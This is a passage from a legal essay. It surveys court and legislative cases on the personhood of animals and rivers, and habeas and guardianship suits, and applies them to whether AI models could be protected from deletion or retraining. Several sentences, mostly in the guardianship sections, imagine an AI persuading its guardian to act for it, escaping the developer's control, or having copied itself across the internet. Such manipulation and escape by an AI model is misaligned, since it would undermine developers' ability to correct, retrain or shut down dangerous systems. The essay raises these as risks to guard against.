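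An appeals court reversed the declaration of personhood in June 2016. By then the city was preparing to close the zoo and turn it into an ecological park, and in 2019 it sent Sandra to a sanctuary in Florida, as AFADA had wanted. Advocates who cite Sandra as the first nonhuman person often leave out the reversal.

The ruling for Cecilia, a chimpanzee at the zoo in Mendoza, western Argentina, went further. She had been alone since her two companions died, and AFADA petitioned for her too. On 3 November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted the writ of habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a nonhuman subject of rights, and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia arrived there in April 2017. No American court has issued a comparable ruling for an animal.

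Mauricio reasoned that great apes are sentient beings with a right to live in conditions suited to their species. She also relied on the clause in Argentina's constitution that protects the environment. Argentine law had no procedure designed for a captive animal, and she thought habeas corpus was the closest fit. McGinley took almost the opposite approach in Pennsylvania, treating the absence of animals from the law as a reason to leave the matter to legislators.

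But the zoo was no longer fighting the case. The province's lawyers opposed the petition at first, but during the proceedings the two sides agreed that Cecilia should go to Brazil. In her order, Mauricio mentioned that agreement and thanked the zoo's managers for their cooperation. Nobody appealed, so no higher court examined her reasoning. The case shows that a judge can use habeas corpus to move an ape to a sanctuary, but it is weak evidence that Mauricio could have done so against an owner who kept fighting the move.

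### Estrellita in Ecuador

Ana Beatriz Burbano, a librarian, kept a woolly monkey named Estrellita in her home for eighteen years. This was illegal, and in September 2019 the authorities seized Estrellita and took her to a zoo, where she died within about a month. Burbano did not know Estrellita had died when she filed a habeas corpus petition in December to get her back.

The lower courts refused, but Ecuador's Constitutional Court chose the case to develop the law. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, and on 27 January 2022 the court held, by seven votes to two, that these rights also protect individual wild animals. It found that the authorities had violated Estrellita's rights by moving her without considering her individual needs, and that Burbano had also violated them by keeping her in a private house, which was unsuitable for a woolly monkey.

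The court did not grant the habeas petition because Estrellita had died before Burbano filed it, but it accepted that habeas corpus could be a suitable remedy for an animal in another case. It ordered the environment ministry to write rules for the treatment of seized animals and started a process for drafting a law on animal rights. The judges said that animals' rights differ from humans' and depend on the species and its place in nature, so people in Ecuador may still fish and eat meat.

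Headlines about a monkey winning legal rights are accurate in a sense, but the monkey had been dead for more than two years when the court ruled. An American court would probably have dismissed such a case as moot, because no order could still help the monkey. American courts make an exception for wrongs that tend to end before a court can review them. Someone who sued over a deleted model could try to use that exception by arguing that developers will delete other models just as quickly, but her argument would be about future models because the court could not restore the old one.

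### Why the courts disagreed

The American rulings depend heavily on the word "person", but differences in wording do not fully explain the split. None of the four states' habeas statutes expressly excludes animals. When AFADA first went to court for Sandra, Argentina's civil code was hardly more favourable to animals. It recognised beings with "characteristic signs of humanity" and incorporeal entities such as companies, but had no category for a nonhuman person. The American judges left this kind of gap to the legislature, while Liberatori and Mauricio filled it themselves.

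A judge as willing as Mauricio to fill gaps could in principle protect software as well as an ape, and the text would not prevent it. But Mauricio and Liberatori also had other law to build on, including a 1954 Argentine cruelty statute that describes animals as victims. No equivalent statute treats software as a victim, so a judge who wanted to protect an AI would have much less law to build on.

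Ecuador's constitution gave its judges the strongest legal basis of any court in these cases, but it is also the least useful for AI. It describes nature as the place "where life is reproduced and occurs". That definition includes a monkey, but it would include a language model only if a court stretched it to cover everything. Ecuador has also granted rights to rivers and forests without requiring evidence that they think or feel. Someone petitioning for an AI could cite this to show that legal rights do not always require a mind, but would still need another legal source for the AI's rights.

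The looser standing rules in Ecuador and Argentina could make it easier to bring a case about software. Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights. Argentina's lets associations bring an amparo over certain collective interests, including those of consumers and the environment. A group of chatbot users in Argentina might therefore get into court over the withdrawal of a model without claiming that the model is a person. But they would be asserting their own interests as consumers, which a refund or a longer notice period might satisfy.

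Restrictions on who may file were not the main obstacle in the American cases. Pennsylvania's statute allows petitions "by or on behalf of" a detained person, and New York has a similar rule. When the judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania held that the elephants lacked standing, they meant that the elephants were not persons. Letting more people file for an AI would not help in those states unless the law on personhood also changed.

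The choice of complaint mattered too. AFADA complained about how Sandra and Cecilia were living, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project objects to captivity itself, so Liberatori could order better care without deciding that zoos are unlawful. An AI petitioner could likewise ask for something modest, such as an archived copy of the weights or a few weeks' notice before deletion. The petitioner would still need a legal basis for the request, but a judge could grant it much more easily than an order to keep the system running.

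The owner's attitude probably explains more about these outcomes than the American advocates would like. Mendoza's zoo agreed to let Cecilia go, and Buenos Aires gave up Sandra while it was closing its zoo. The zoos in Colorado and Pennsylvania and the city of Honolulu fought to keep their elephants. A developer willing to preserve a model does not need a court order, and one that thinks a model is dangerous would fight such an order at least as hard as the zoos did.

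A developer might also want to lose, for example to shift liability onto its software. It could let a friendly petitioner sue it and then agree to an order that called the system a person. Federal courts refuse to decide lawsuits in which both sides want the same result, but state courts follow their own rules. A judge could guard against such collusion by approving only an agreement to preserve the system's weights, which would work just as well without a ruling on personhood.

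## Rivers with legal personality, and guardianship as a model

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Nobody had to collect evidence that the river had a mind, whereas the lawyers for the chimpanzees and elephants spent years collecting evidence about animal minds. Judges in Colombia and India and legislators in Spain have given similar status to other bodies of water. Chesterman distinguishes inherent reasons for legal personality, which rest on moral worth, from instrumental reasons, which treat personality as a useful device. The river cases rest largely on instrumental reasons, so they are a natural precedent for an AI whose consciousness nobody can establish. But a river cannot instruct a lawyer, so the effect of its rights depends on what the people who act for it can do, and the four countries chose very different people.

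### The Whanganui's two guardians

Māori tribes, or iwi, along the Whanganui regard the river as an ancestor, and they had disputed the government's control of it since the nineteenth century. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled their claims. It describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole", which reflects the iwi's understanding. Section 14 gives the river all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, and makes an office called Te Pou Tupua responsible for exercising them.

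Two people hold the office together, one nominated by the iwi and the other by the government, and the two nominators jointly appoint both. The guardians must act in the river's interests. When Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira became the first pair, the Whanganui Chronicle explained that the role represents neither the Crown nor the iwi. The guardians serve for three years, and neither nominator acting alone can remove either of them. They publish an annual report, the country's Auditor-General audits them, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

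Their powers are modest. Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must take its legal status into account and explain how they did so. The river owns the parts of its bed that the government used to own, and nobody may sell them. But the Act preserves existing private property and permits, and a company that wants to take or dam the water does not need the guardians' consent. The NZ Herald reported that the first tests of the law were the removal of power lines across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. A guardian with similar powers over an AI could comment on a planned shutdown and perhaps demand written reasons, but could not veto it.

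### The Atrato

Colombia's Constitutional Court created a guardianship without a statute. Black and Indigenous communities along the Atrato River had complained that illegal gold mining was poisoning the water with mercury and that the authorities had failed to stop it. In November 2016, the court found that this failure violated the communities' rights, including their rights to life, health and water. It then declared the river itself a subject of rights and ordered the government and the communities to choose one representative each to act as the river's guardians. The president assigned the government's role to the environment ministry, and the communities chose a group of fourteen people.

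The ministry appointed as the river's guardian had been one of the defendants and was partly responsible for the neglect. The court also set deadlines for cleaning up the river and ending illegal mining, and told public watchdogs to monitor progress, but illegal mining continued for years.

A judge who wanted to appoint a guardian for an AI without waiting for a legislature could cite the Atrato ruling. But the court in that case could have ordered the clean-up to protect the communities even without calling the river a subject of rights. A petitioner who wanted to stop a chatbot from being switched off would seldom have a comparable human claim to support her request.

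### The Ganges and the Yamuna

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. Indian courts have long treated Hindu idols as legal persons that own property through human managers. In 2000, India's Supreme Court extended this status to the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, but only to a copy that worshippers have installed in a temple or another recognised public place.

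The ruling on the scripture is about as close as a court has come to making a text a person, and its limit could be useful for AI. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, so if every copy were a person, a developer that made a backup would create another ward of the court. A judge who followed the Indian approach could instead recognise one installation as a person and treat the other copies as property.

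The Uttarakhand High Court appointed three officials as the rivers' "human face": the director of the national programme for cleaning the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and its chief lawyer. The state asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the rivers also flow through other states, where its officials have no authority. It also asked whether flood victims could now sue the chief secretary for damages. The Supreme Court stayed the ruling on 7 July 2017, less than four months after the High Court issued it.

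Both objections would apply to an AI. A company may run the same model in data centres in several countries, and a guardian appointed in Vermont could not give orders in all of them. If the model were a person with liabilities, someone it had harmed might also try to sue its guardian. Few people would accept the job without the protection that New Zealand gives the Whanganui's guardians.

### The Mar Menor

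The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-eastern coast, polluted mainly by industrial farming. *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* (Grodira and Siyez, 2026) reports that 639,826 people signed a citizens' proposal to give it legal personality. Parliament passed the proposal in September 2022, with only the far-right party Vox against it. The law gives the lagoon and its basin the right to exist and evolve naturally, and to be protected, conserved and restored.

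Fifty-two Vox deputies challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it by seven votes to five in *STC 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). The majority rejected the argument that giving a lagoon rights diminishes human dignity. It reasoned that legal personality differs in nature from human personality, and that legislators may use it to protect the environment. The five dissenters objected that the law seemed to create a rights holder with no obligations. A New York court had refused to free Tommy the chimpanzee for much the same reason, but the objection failed in Spain, probably because a legislature had already chosen to grant the lagoon personality.

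The lagoon has many more representatives than the Whanganui. A committee of thirteen has three members from the national government, three from the region and seven citizens. A second body represents local towns and groups such as farmers, fishermen and unions, and a third consists of unpaid scientists. Anyone else may sue in the lagoon's name, under what the court called a kind of universal power of attorney. Those who win recover their costs and need not post security for interim orders, although a court would normally ask for security before deciding the case.

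The lagoon's guardians have struggled to make the authorities listen. Teresa Vicente, the law professor who led the campaign, resigned as president of the committee in 2025 over what she called "blocking" by the national and regional administrations, which both have seats on it. Ramón Pagán, another guardian, told Grodira and Siyez that the regional government had not contacted the lagoon's representatives. He was happier with the environment ministry, which consults them and is investing more than €670 million in the area. A royal decree in the official gazette (BOE, 2025) organised the three bodies into a single institution. But El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026) describes the guardians again asking the authorities for information about water management. Vicente says that some lost species are reappearing, while Pagán calls the lagoon's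 condition critical. With so much public money going into restoration, it would be hard to tell how much the lagoon's legal status had contributed to any recovery.

The lagoon's status also has little legal effect outside Spain. Its lawyers had claimed that the European Court of Human Rights endorsed its "ecological legal personality". El País' *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara que no ha avalado la "personalidad jurídica"* (2026) reports that the court denied this in October 2026, saying that the lagoon cannot be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights because it is neither a person nor a group of people. Chesterman expects that if one state gave an AI legal personality, others would probably recognise it. But the lagoon's case suggests that an AI could be a legal person in one court and still have no right to bring a complaint in another.

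### Lake Erie and other American failures

In August 2014, pollution in Lake Erie left the city of Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for nearly three days. Residents responded by campaigning for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights. On 26 February 2019, about sixty per cent of voters approved adding it to the city's charter. It declared that the lake and its watershed had a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and let the city or any resident sue to enforce that right. A farming business called Drewes Farms sued to overturn the measure within hours of the vote, and a federal judge struck it down exactly a year later (Toledo Blade, 2020).

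The lake's rights were never in force long enough for anyone to use them. With the city's agreement, the court had issued a preliminary injunction that blocked enforcement until the lawsuit ended. The lake had no guardian to object, and the residents' group Toledoans for Safe Water took part only by filing a friend-of-the-court brief.

In the *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), Judge Jack Zouhary of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio gave two main reasons for his decision. First, he found the rights too vague. Nobody could tell whether catching fish, pulling up weeds or irrigating a field would violate them, yet businesses and governments that violated them faced the maximum fine. Spain's law uses similar words, but the country's Constitutional Court refused to consider the same objection because judges could work out the consequences from other laws.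 Spain's law also creates no penalties of its own, so a farmer there has less reason to fear an unexpected fine. Second, Zouhary found that a lake bordering four states and two countries is not a city's internal affair.

Other American attempts also failed. In 2017, environmental activists sued Colorado in the name of the Colorado River, acting as its next friends, but withdrew the case after the state's lawyers threatened to seek penalties. Voters in Orange County, Florida, gave rights to local waters in 2020. A judge later dismissed a lawsuit brought in the name of several of those waters because state law barred counties from granting such rights.

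A city that voted to give AI systems a right to exist would have similar trouble. A developer could sue before anyone enforced the measure, as Drewes Farms did, and ask whether fixing a bug or changing a chatbot's instructions would now be an offence. Zouhary thought Toledo could probably have passed a valid law against water pollution, citing Madison, Wisconsin, whose limits on phosphorus fertiliser had survived a lawsuit. For AI, a legislature could require developers to keep the weights of retired models for a fixed number of years. That rule would be clear to developers and wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a model is a person.

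### What a court could do under existing law

Seth Brunell called himself the guardian of four entities in OpenAI's software, but an ordinary guardianship court could hardly have appointed him. Vermont's adult guardianship statute covers people who are at least 18 and whose mental condition leaves them unable to manage some of their affairs. It also calls for an evaluation by a mental health professional. The rules for minors are written for children. Courts that handle guardianship generally have only the powers that statutes give them, so even a sympathetic judge would have little room to extend guardianship to software.

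A judge has more freedom when a valid lawsuit is already under way, such as a user's suit over his own loss. She can ask an independent lawyer to argue the AI's side as a friend of the court, a role that does not require a client. She can also appoint a neutral expert to examine the model. Neither would have a guardian's power to settle the case or appeal.

In 2007, the authorities seized more than fifty pit bulls from a property owned by the football player Michael Vick, who had run a dogfighting ring there. A federal court in Virginia appointed Rebecca Huss, a law professor, as the dogs' guardian and special master, and she recommended what should happen to each of them. The judge could appoint her without deciding whether a dog is a person. Most of the dogs went to sanctuaries or foster homes, and Vick paid about $928,000 towards their care. But an AI's guardian would probably have to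 overcome an owner who wanted to switch it off. Huss faced no such owner, because the government was taking ownership of the dogs and supported her appointment.

Connecticut has created a more regular role. Since 2016, its judges have been able to appoint an advocate in criminal cases about cruelty to a cat or dog. The advocates are volunteer lawyers or supervised law students, who can review records, talk to witnesses and make recommendations. They officially represent "the interests of justice", so the legislature did not have to decide whether an animal can be a client.

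An advocate of this kind can notice what a regulator misses. Holden's *Nonhuman Personhood* describes Dolphinaris, an Arizona aquarium where four of eight dolphins died within two years of its opening. Federal inspectors visited four times between 2016 and 2018 and found no violations of the Animal Welfare Act. An advocate responsible only for the dolphins' interests might have asked why they kept dying. But Connecticut's advocates depend on a prosecutor to bring a case, and no American law criminalizes cruelty to software.

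Pet trusts can be enforced without a prosecutor. Every American state lets people leave money in trust for an animal's care, and a court can appoint someone to make sure the trustee spends it properly. A court can also reduce an excessive gift. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million for her dog, and a New York judge cut the sum to $2 million. Pet trust laws cover only animals, but many states also allow trusts for other purposes with no human beneficiary, often for up to 21 years. A developer could use one to pay for storing a retired model, and so could someone who had downloaded a model's weights. A ChatGPT user could not put the model's weights in trust, because OpenAI owns them.

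### Choosing a guardian

If a legislature did authorise guardians for AI systems, the developer would be the best-informed candidate, and it holds the weights and can pay for the system's upkeep. But it is also the party that wants to shut the system down. Many states bar a nursing home's owners and employees from becoming guardians of its residents, unless they are relatives, because the home has a financial interest in decisions about the residents' care. The same reasoning would exclude a developer and its employees.

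A devoted user would have a different conflict of interest as guardian. He may want the model to stay unchanged because he enjoys its company, even if retraining would be better for the model. He may also have learned what it supposedly wants from long conversations in which he and the model influenced each other. Courts usually worry that a guardian will exploit a helpless ward, but with a persuasive AI they would also have to consider whether it had persuaded the guardian to act for it.

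An advocacy group would have lawyers and experience, but it might care more about setting a precedent than about getting a good result for one system. If a developer privately offered to preserve a model's weights in return for ending the case, the guardian ought to consider accepting, but the group might prefer to take the case to a higher court. A state agency would have less reason to seek publicity, but it could hardly oppose a shutdown that its own government had ordered. The Atrato and Mar Menor cases suggest that officials can be reluctant guardians even when they face no such conflict.

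Members of the Mullick family in Calcutta disagreed about whether one of them could move the family's Hindu idol to his own house when it was his turn to worship it. In 1925, the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British India, held that the idol should have a disinterested next friend to represent it. A judge could likewise appoint as the AI's guardian someone with no ties to the developer, the petitioner or the government. She could require the guardian to disclose any payments and any private conversations with the model, and order the developer to pay the guardian's fees through the court so that the developer could not threaten to withhold them.

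New Zealand instead tries to balance the competing interests by letting each side nominate one guardian. This might work for slow decisions about a model's storage, but if the two guardians disagreed, they could delay an urgent decision about a dangerous model.

Even an independent guardian might not be able to represent two versions of the same model. If a developer wanted to retire the older version to free computer chips for the newer one, the guardian could not argue for both. The same conflict could arise between a model and a character it plays, if retraining would improve the model but make the character disappear.

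### What a guardian could agree to

Guardians of human beings often agree to things their wards resist, such as surgery. They generally try to decide as the ward would have decided or, if they can't tell, to do what is best for the ward. The first approach works reasonably well for a patient who expressed clear views before she fell ill, but badly for an AI, whose stated wishes may only reflect its training or a user's prompts. An AI's guardian would mostly have to decide what was good for the system, with very little evidence.

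Suspension, which resembles a general anaesthetic with no fixed end, would be the easiest step for the guardian to approve. She could ask for a second copy in secure storage, a date for reviewing the decision and notice before any deletion. She would struggle to justify a refusal if the developer was investigating dangerous behaviour.

Retraining is more like a treatment that changes someone's personality. In 1983, the highest court in Massachusetts held that, except in emergencies, a judge must decide whether to give antipsychotic drugs to an unwilling patient who can't make the decision himself. Requiring a judge to rule on every software update would make a model almost impossible to maintain. A guardian could instead approve routine changes in advance and ask the developer to save a copy of the weights before a major one, though this wouldn't settle whether the old and new versions are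 the same ward.

Deletion would be much harder for a guardian to approve. A guardian can sometimes agree to end a patient's life support, but in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that the patient would have wanted this. An AI's guardian would rarely have such evidence. Since storage is cheap, she would also have little reason to agree to deletion, unless the stored copy was dangerous, for instance because someone might steal and run it.

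The Whanganui's guardians must act in the river's interests. A guardian with the same duty to an AI might have to oppose its shutdown even if she thought it was dangerous, which could make the public less safe. A legislature could limit this risk by copying New Zealand's rule on water, so that the developer could suspend a system without the guardian's consent but would have to hear her objections. Only deletion would be subject to her veto or require a judge's approval. The guardian would also need to examine the system without receiving a copy of it, because a dangerous AI that persuaded her to help it could otherwise use her to escape the developer's control.

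## Lawsuits in animals' names, and by people claiming a loss of their own

Animal advocates have also brought two kinds of lawsuit that do not depend on habeas corpus. In one, the animal is named as the plaintiff, and the suit alleges that someone broke a particular law. In the other, a person sues over what they lose when an animal suffers or disappears. Animals have had little success as plaintiffs, but courts have often allowed people to sue over their own losses, and those people have sometimes won.

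### All the world's whales

In 2002, a Hawaii lawyer named Lanny Sinkin sued President George W. Bush and the defence secretary in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, which he called the Cetacean Community. The Navy had developed a sonar to find quiet submarines, and its pulses can travel hundreds of miles under water. Sinkin said it damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating. He wanted an injunction against using it in wartime or periods of heightened threat until the government had carried out the reviews required by environmental laws. The case had no human plaintiff, so the judges had to decide whether animals can sue in their own name.

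In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), Judge William Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found nothing in Article III of the Constitution that limits lawsuits to humans. Companies, trusts and even ships can sue, as can infants and people in a coma, so Congress could authorise a suit in an animal's name. He found, however, that Congress had not done so. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but he thought it obvious that animals were "the protected rather than the protectors", and reasoned that Congress should have said so plainly if it wanted animals to sue.

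The Act's definition of "person" ends with "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The whales' suit failed even though a whale off the Californian coast is arguably such an entity. A lawyer for an AI might rely on similar words in another statute, since a system running on servers in California is arguably such an entity too, but under Fletcher's rule Congress would presumably have to mention AI systems.

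An earlier Ninth Circuit opinion had seemed more open to animal plaintiffs. In 1988, the court wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right", and two trial judges later relied on that sentence to let other animals sue. Fletcher dismissed it as a rhetorical flourish, because the Sierra Club and other humans had sued alongside the palila and one plaintiff with standing is enough. The ABA Journal's *A horse is a horse—of course?* recounts that those plaintiffs won and the state had to remove feral sheep and goats from the bird's habitat. A user with a valid claim of his own could similarly name a chatbot as a fellow plaintiff in the title of his lawsuit. The judge might leave the name in the title without deciding anything about the chatbot, though news reports would probably treat it as more significant.

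Humans also had more success than the whales in challenging the sonar. While the whales' lawsuit was failing, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which later lost *Winter*, obtained a permanent injunction restricting the Navy's routine peacetime use of the same system in waters especially rich in marine life.

### Naruto's photographs

In 2011, the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. Slater published them in a book. In 2015, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an American animal rights group, sued him for copyright infringement as Naruto's next friend. Antje Engelhardt, a researcher who had known Naruto since his birth, joined the suit but withdrew during the appeal.

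PETA lost *Naruto v. Slater* in the Ninth Circuit in 2018. Judge Carlos Bea accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing, but only because *Cetacean Community* bound him. He thought that decision was wrong and urged his court to reconsider it, but it did not. Naruto's claim failed because the Copyright Act does not mention animals, and its rules on what an author's widow and children inherit imply that authors are human. In March 2025, another federal appeals court read the Act similarly and held that a machine cannot be an author.

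Bea also held that nobody may act as an animal's next friend in federal court unless Congress expressly allows it. He still decided the copyright question, because competent lawyers had argued Naruto's side. Judge N. R. Smith objected that this would let any stranger sue on behalf of "anyone or anything". He also pointed out that a judgment binds the party in whose name someone sues. In the case of an AI, a devoted user who lost a badly prepared lawsuit in its name might prevent a better lawyer from raising the same claims later.

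After an unpromising hearing, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and vacate the lower court's unfavourable ruling. The judges refused, and Bea wrote that PETA seemed to be using Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". This is a little unfair, because protecting the macaques' habitat probably helps them more than a copyright would.

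### Five orcas and the Thirteenth Amendment

PETA had earlier tried to avoid needing a statute by relying on the Constitution. In October 2011, it and five individuals sued SeaWorld as next friends of the orcas Tilikum, Katina, Corky, Kasatka and Ulises. They argued that SeaWorld was holding the orcas as slaves, in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment. Martine Rothblatt had already made the same claim for BINA48, but in a mock trial.

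Judge Jeffrey Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc* (2012) within four months. He relied on what the words of the Thirteenth Amendment ordinarily meant when Congress proposed it. An 1864 dictionary defined slavery as the subjection of one person to another's will, and the Emancipation Proclamation had freed "persons held as slaves". Miller also noted that the amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and that courts convict only persons. PETA replied that judges had extended other constitutional rights as society changed, for example when they ended racial segregation in schools. Miller answered that phrases such as "due process" leave room for that, but that the Thirteenth Amendment deals only with slavery, which he considered uniquely human.

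The point about crime is weak, because the Thirteenth Amendment protects babies, who cannot be convicted either. But the rest of Miller's reasoning would apply to an AI. A statute that gave AI systems the kind of personhood companies have would probably not change the result, because shareholders own companies and nobody thinks this violates the amendment.

The amendment is also a poor basis for an order against shutdown. It forbids holding people and making them work, and a developer that switches off a system has stopped making it work. A court that accepted the slavery argument might order the developer to release the system, which would raise the same problems as release under habeas corpus.

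### A horse called Justice

The whales and the macaque lost partly because no statute authorised them to sue, and the orcas lost because the amendment their lawyers cited did not cover them. The lawyers for an Oregon horse started with a stronger case, because the horse's owner had admitted breaking a law meant to protect animals like him.

In March 2017, a neighbour persuaded Gwendolyn Vercher to have a vet examine her horse. The horse was 300 pounds underweight and had frostbite injuries that would need costly care. Vercher gave him up to a rescue organisation and pleaded guilty to criminal neglect. She agreed to pay for his care up to 6 July 2017. Kim Mosiman, who ran the organisation, renamed him Justice and set up a trust for his upkeep. In 2018, she sued Vercher in his name for the cost of his care after that date and for his pain and suffering.

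In *Justice v. Vercher* (2022), Judge Ortega of the Oregon Court of Appeals held that only humans and legal entities created by legislation can sue under the state's common law. Oregon's cruelty laws limit what owners may do with their animals, but in her view they do not give the animals rights. She also doubted that anyone could act as the horse's guardian. She reasoned that a neglected horse presumably wants food, but that this does not mean he wants to sue his former owner for damages. In a footnote, she gave the name "Justice" as an example of how people can use an animal for their own purposes. The trial court had ordered Mosiman's side to pay $1,500 towards Vercher's legal fees, according to the ABA Journal. The Oregon Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2023.

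Ortega left open a narrower solution, in which the legislature could let a person sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages in specified cases without making the animal a legal person. A legislature that required developers to store retired models could likewise name an official to sue any developer that didn't.

### Could an AI sue on the same reasoning?

Meltzer, a government lawyer in Los Angeles, argued that the Constitution does not bar an AI from suing. He imagined a superintelligent AI that had already escaped and copied itself across the internet. He thought Congress should let such a system sue, partly because a sentient entity at least as intelligent as a human would deserve dignified treatment, including access to the courts.

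California is a good place to make his argument because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, and *Cetacean Community* binds the state's federal trial judges. Judges in other parts of the country don't have to follow it, and the U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Smith had "grave doubts" that even an act of Congress could let an animal sue through a next friend.

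An AI would also have to show an injury. The whales alleged physical harm and Naruto a loss of money, both of which courts have always recognised. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), decided after Meltzer wrote, the Supreme Court held that Congress can treat a harm as an injury only if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally accepted. Deletion resembles death if the AI has a life to lose, or the destruction of property if the AI owns its weights, but a developer would dispute both claims. The closest comparison may be a company, which can sue to prevent its own forced dissolution although it feels nothing. If Congress gave AI systems a legal existence and a right to keep it, an AI could probably show an injury without proving that it was conscious.

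Burke (2004), in *Can We Stand for It?*, proposed that Congress let endangered animals sue through human proxies. That would be a fairly small change, because the Endangered Species Act already forbids people to harm those animals. No federal law forbids a developer to delete its own model, so an AI with the right to sue would still have no case unless Congress also prohibited the deletion.

### Mineral King and a zoo visitor

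In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company planned a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club sued to stop the federal government from approving it. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can injure people who enjoy them. But the club had not said that any of its members used the valley. It had relied on its long-standing interest in conservation, and the Court ruled four to three that such an interest alone does not count as an injury.

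Justice William Douglas, dissenting, would have let the valley be the plaintiff. He wrote that the law already treated ships and companies as parties to lawsuits, and that people who knew a place intimately could speak for it. Under the majority's approach, the club only had to amend its complaint to mention its members' visits, and it did so. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress made the valley part of Sequoia National Park. Most environmental groups have since sued on behalf of members who use the place they want to protect.

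In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Glickman* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a man's distress at seeing particular animals in inhumane conditions was enough of a personal injury to give him standing to sue. Marc Jurnove had visited a game farm on Long Island at least nine times in about a year and was upset by the way its primates lived, including a chimpanzee kept alone. He sued the Department of Agriculture, arguing that its rules were too weak to satisfy a law requiring conditions that promote primates' psychological well-being. Two years after ruling that he had standing, the court upheld the rules, and Jurnove lost the case.

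Tom Rider, a former circus worker, was in a position more like that of someone attached to a chatbot. He said he had bonded with the elephants he worked with at Ringling Bros., and he and several animal groups sued the circus's owner, a private company, under the Endangered Species Act. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2003 based on his claims. After a trial, the judge did not believe him, partly because the groups had paid him at least $190,000 over the years. The groups eventually paid the owner about $25 million in settlements.

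### What an attached user could claim

A user could probably prove attachment better than Rider did, since a chat history records every conversation and its date. A judge who followed *Glickman* might accept the end of that relationship as an injury, although the Vermont court treated Seth Brunell's own loss as interrupted income. The user would find it much harder to name a law that the developer had broken. Jurnove and Rider each relied on a statute that protected the animals they cared about. Jurnove would have had nobody to sue if the game farm had closed and sold its chimpanzee, even though he would never have seen it again.

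The contract usually favours the developer. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use allowed it to discontinue a service if it gave notice and refunded prepaid fees, and required arbitration for most disputes. A user who accepted these terms would struggle to argue that the withdrawal itself was a breach. The user would have a stronger claim if the company had promised to keep a particular model available until a certain date, but a court would normally award money for breaking that promise rather than order the company to keep the model running.

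Even a user who won his lawsuit might do little for the AI. He wants to keep talking to it, so a stored copy would be useless to him, but a new model that imitated it convincingly might satisfy him completely. An order protecting his interest would keep the service running unchanged, at least for him, which could stop the developer from retraining a model that had begun to behave dangerously.

### A right to listen

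Some litigants have relied on the First Amendment, which protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak. On 6 March 2025, PETA sued two federal health agencies, claiming a "right to listen" to macaques in a government laboratory. PETA's *NIH, NIMH Sued to Allow Audio-Visual Feed From Inside Federal Monkey Lab* (2025) names four of them, Beamish, Sam Smith, Nick Nack and Guinness, and calls them willing speakers. PETA wanted a live video feed, day and night, including during experiments, but did not ask the court to change how the laboratory treated the monkeys.

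Judge Paula Xinis dismissed the case in February 2026. Simpson's *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails* explains that the judge found that the agencies had immunity and that PETA lacked standing. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Force Government to Provide Live Feed* (2026), a listener must show that a speaker is willing to convey the information and that the listener has "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker". PETA had no such connection to these monkeys and no authority for treating their sounds as protected speech. Xinis called PETA's theory "boundless" because it would let anyone interested in animal noises sue.

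A ChatGPT user has a much more specific connection to the model he talks to, and its output is in words, but it is unsettled whether those words count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, one reason it gave was that Garcia wanted a court order that would fundamentally alter the chatbots.

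In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the company could invoke its users' rights, as a beer seller in an earlier case had invoked her customers' rights. But Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called any suggestion that such words are not speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" and thought the real question was who is speaking. The case later settled, so no appeals court decided whether the output was speech.

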